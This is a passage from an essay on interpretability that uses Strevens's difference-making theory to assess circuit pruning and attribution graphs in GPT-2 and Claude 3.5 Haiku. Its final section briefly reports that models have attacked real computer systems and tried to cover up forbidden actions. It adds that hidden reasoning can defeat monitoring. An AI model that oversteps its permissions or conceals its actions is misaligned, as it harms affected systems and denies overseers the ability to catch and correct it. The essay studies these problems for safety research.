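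An explanation of one answer may mention neurons that play no part in the next, just as an explanation of one broken window may mention a rock and not a brick. This becomes a problem when we want to explain a regularity across many answers. If different neurons do similar work on different inputs, Strevens would look for a weaker statement that covers them all, such as "enough neurons signalled that the digits add up to more than nine". A search that can only keep or drop each neuron will drop most of them, and so lose the condition that the different cases share.

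In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger sets of features made the problem worse. They therefore sort features with related meanings into groups by hand and treat each group as one node. This grouping is Strevens's weakening step, which pruning omits. They admit that it takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

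The loss is therefore real when the explanandum is a regularity, and a better test for removing neurons would not recover what is lost. Grouping neurons has its own risk, because the features in a group may promote the same word by quite different processes. Cohesion would then require more than one explanation.

### What the parts do

Ameisen and colleagues note that automated searches isolate the important components but don't interpret them. A reader couldn't learn from a list of the 26 heads in GPT-2's circuit that the model selects the name that has occurred only once.

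Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to learn what the name movers do and how the model avoids the repeated name. They found that the name movers attend strongly to the right name. To see what these heads would do with any name they attended to, they fed names directly through each head's output weights and counted how often the same name was among the five words the head promoted most. The rate was above 95 per cent for each of the three name movers and below 20 per cent for an average head. To find out how the model avoids the repeated name, they built sentences that separated the signal for which name it is from the signal for where it first appeared, and found that both mattered but position mattered more.

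We can't assume that a component does the same thing in every task. Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier. This circuit includes two induction heads, but here their output serves later heads as a signal of where the repeated name first appeared.

Once researchers know what the parts do, they can predict where the behaviour should fail. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary to a story that already named John twice, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4 per cent. Someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, as Wang and colleagues concede, but a bare list of heads would have given no hint of them.

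A circuit that can be run still contains this information, because it includes the trained weights, but pruning doesn't identify which properties of the weights and activations mattered. Naming a head without saying what it did is like explaining the broken window by naming the rock but not its momentum. How much detail is needed depends on what is being explained. It may be enough to say that a head raised the score of "Mary" when explaining a single answer, but an explanation of the general pattern has to include the fact that the head copies whichever name it attends to.

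A rule for removing parts never yields a description of the parts that remain, so neither better pruning nor a different explanandum can supply that description.

### The unexplained remainder

Most circuits also depend on parts of the network that nobody has explained. Wang and colleagues left GPT-2's MLP layers running throughout. Removing any one layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The framework of the explanation therefore includes layers that together matter to the task.

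Anthropic's *attribution graphs* quantify what a circuit leaves unexplained. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's perceptron blocks from features. When substituted for those blocks on its own, the largest version for an 18-layer research model led to the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. For any single prompt, they therefore add corrections for the second network's errors, so that the output matches exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

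The graph shows how much each node contributes to later ones, and Ameisen and colleagues prune it by influence. Suppose that the output receives 3 from feature f and −1 from feature g. Ignoring the signs, f supplies three quarters of the input. If f in turn gets half of its input from a certain word, that word has an influence of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 through f. With all these shares in a matrix A, the total influence along paths of every length is

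B = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, different thresholds gave these results:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
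| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned features. It is unrelated to backups. At the default setting, the remaining features don't account for 30 per cent of the input to those nodes.

A ranking of influences by size doesn't pick out the difference-makers, so it doesn't follow that 30 per cent of the explanation is missing. The poison in Rasputin's body was a large influence that made no difference to whether he died. A small influence can also decide a close contest. Suppose a word wins if its score is above zero, and three features contribute 5, −5.2 and 0.4, for a score of 0.2. The third feature has less than 4 per cent of the influence, so the pruning drops it, but without it the score would be −0.2 and the word would lose. Ameisen and colleagues found that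 influence predicts the effects of removing features fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 for the effect of one feature on another, but it is still the wrong kind of test for what mattered to a particular output.

How much of the remainder matters also depends on what we want to explain about the output. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a language model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next words. Explaining why one word was the most likely may therefore require much less of the network than explaining the probability of every word.

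Some gaps in the graphs come from the choice of framework. Ameisen and colleagues hold each head's attention pattern fixed, so a graph can show what information moved but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about a visit to Aunt Sally and later has to complete "Aunt", the graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show why the model picked that word out of all the earlier ones, which is what we wanted to know. The model presumably picked it because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before, but the method treats that fact as part of the framework. Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

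The graphs also leave out inactive features, and some of these are difference-makers. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. An explanation of why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan has to include the fact that the "can't answer" features were inactive, just as an explanation of the broken window has to rule out anything that would have stopped the rock. Unlike an idle backup, which would have produced the same outcome if it had acted, an active "can't answer" feature would have prevented the answer.

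Error nodes can hide difference-makers too. When somebody asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Something in those words made the difference, but the graph doesn't show what, and this explanatory content would still be missing however carefully they stated the explanandum.

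### Moving away from complete accounts

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a full understanding has proved difficult to reach. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may no longer reveal what is going wrong. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has to find out why. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

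On Strevens's account, explaining why a model tried to hide one action doesn't require understanding the whole model. An investigator needs the difference-makers for that event, and can leave out the rest of the network if it made no difference. Monitoring requires even less, since a reliable warning sign is useful even if it explains nothing.

Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape future models, which is harder with only an explanation of past behaviour. Training changes the weights, so a component that has never affected an answer may begin to do so. To predict the result, researchers need to know about idle backups and suppressed features, including those that explain nothing the model has done so far.
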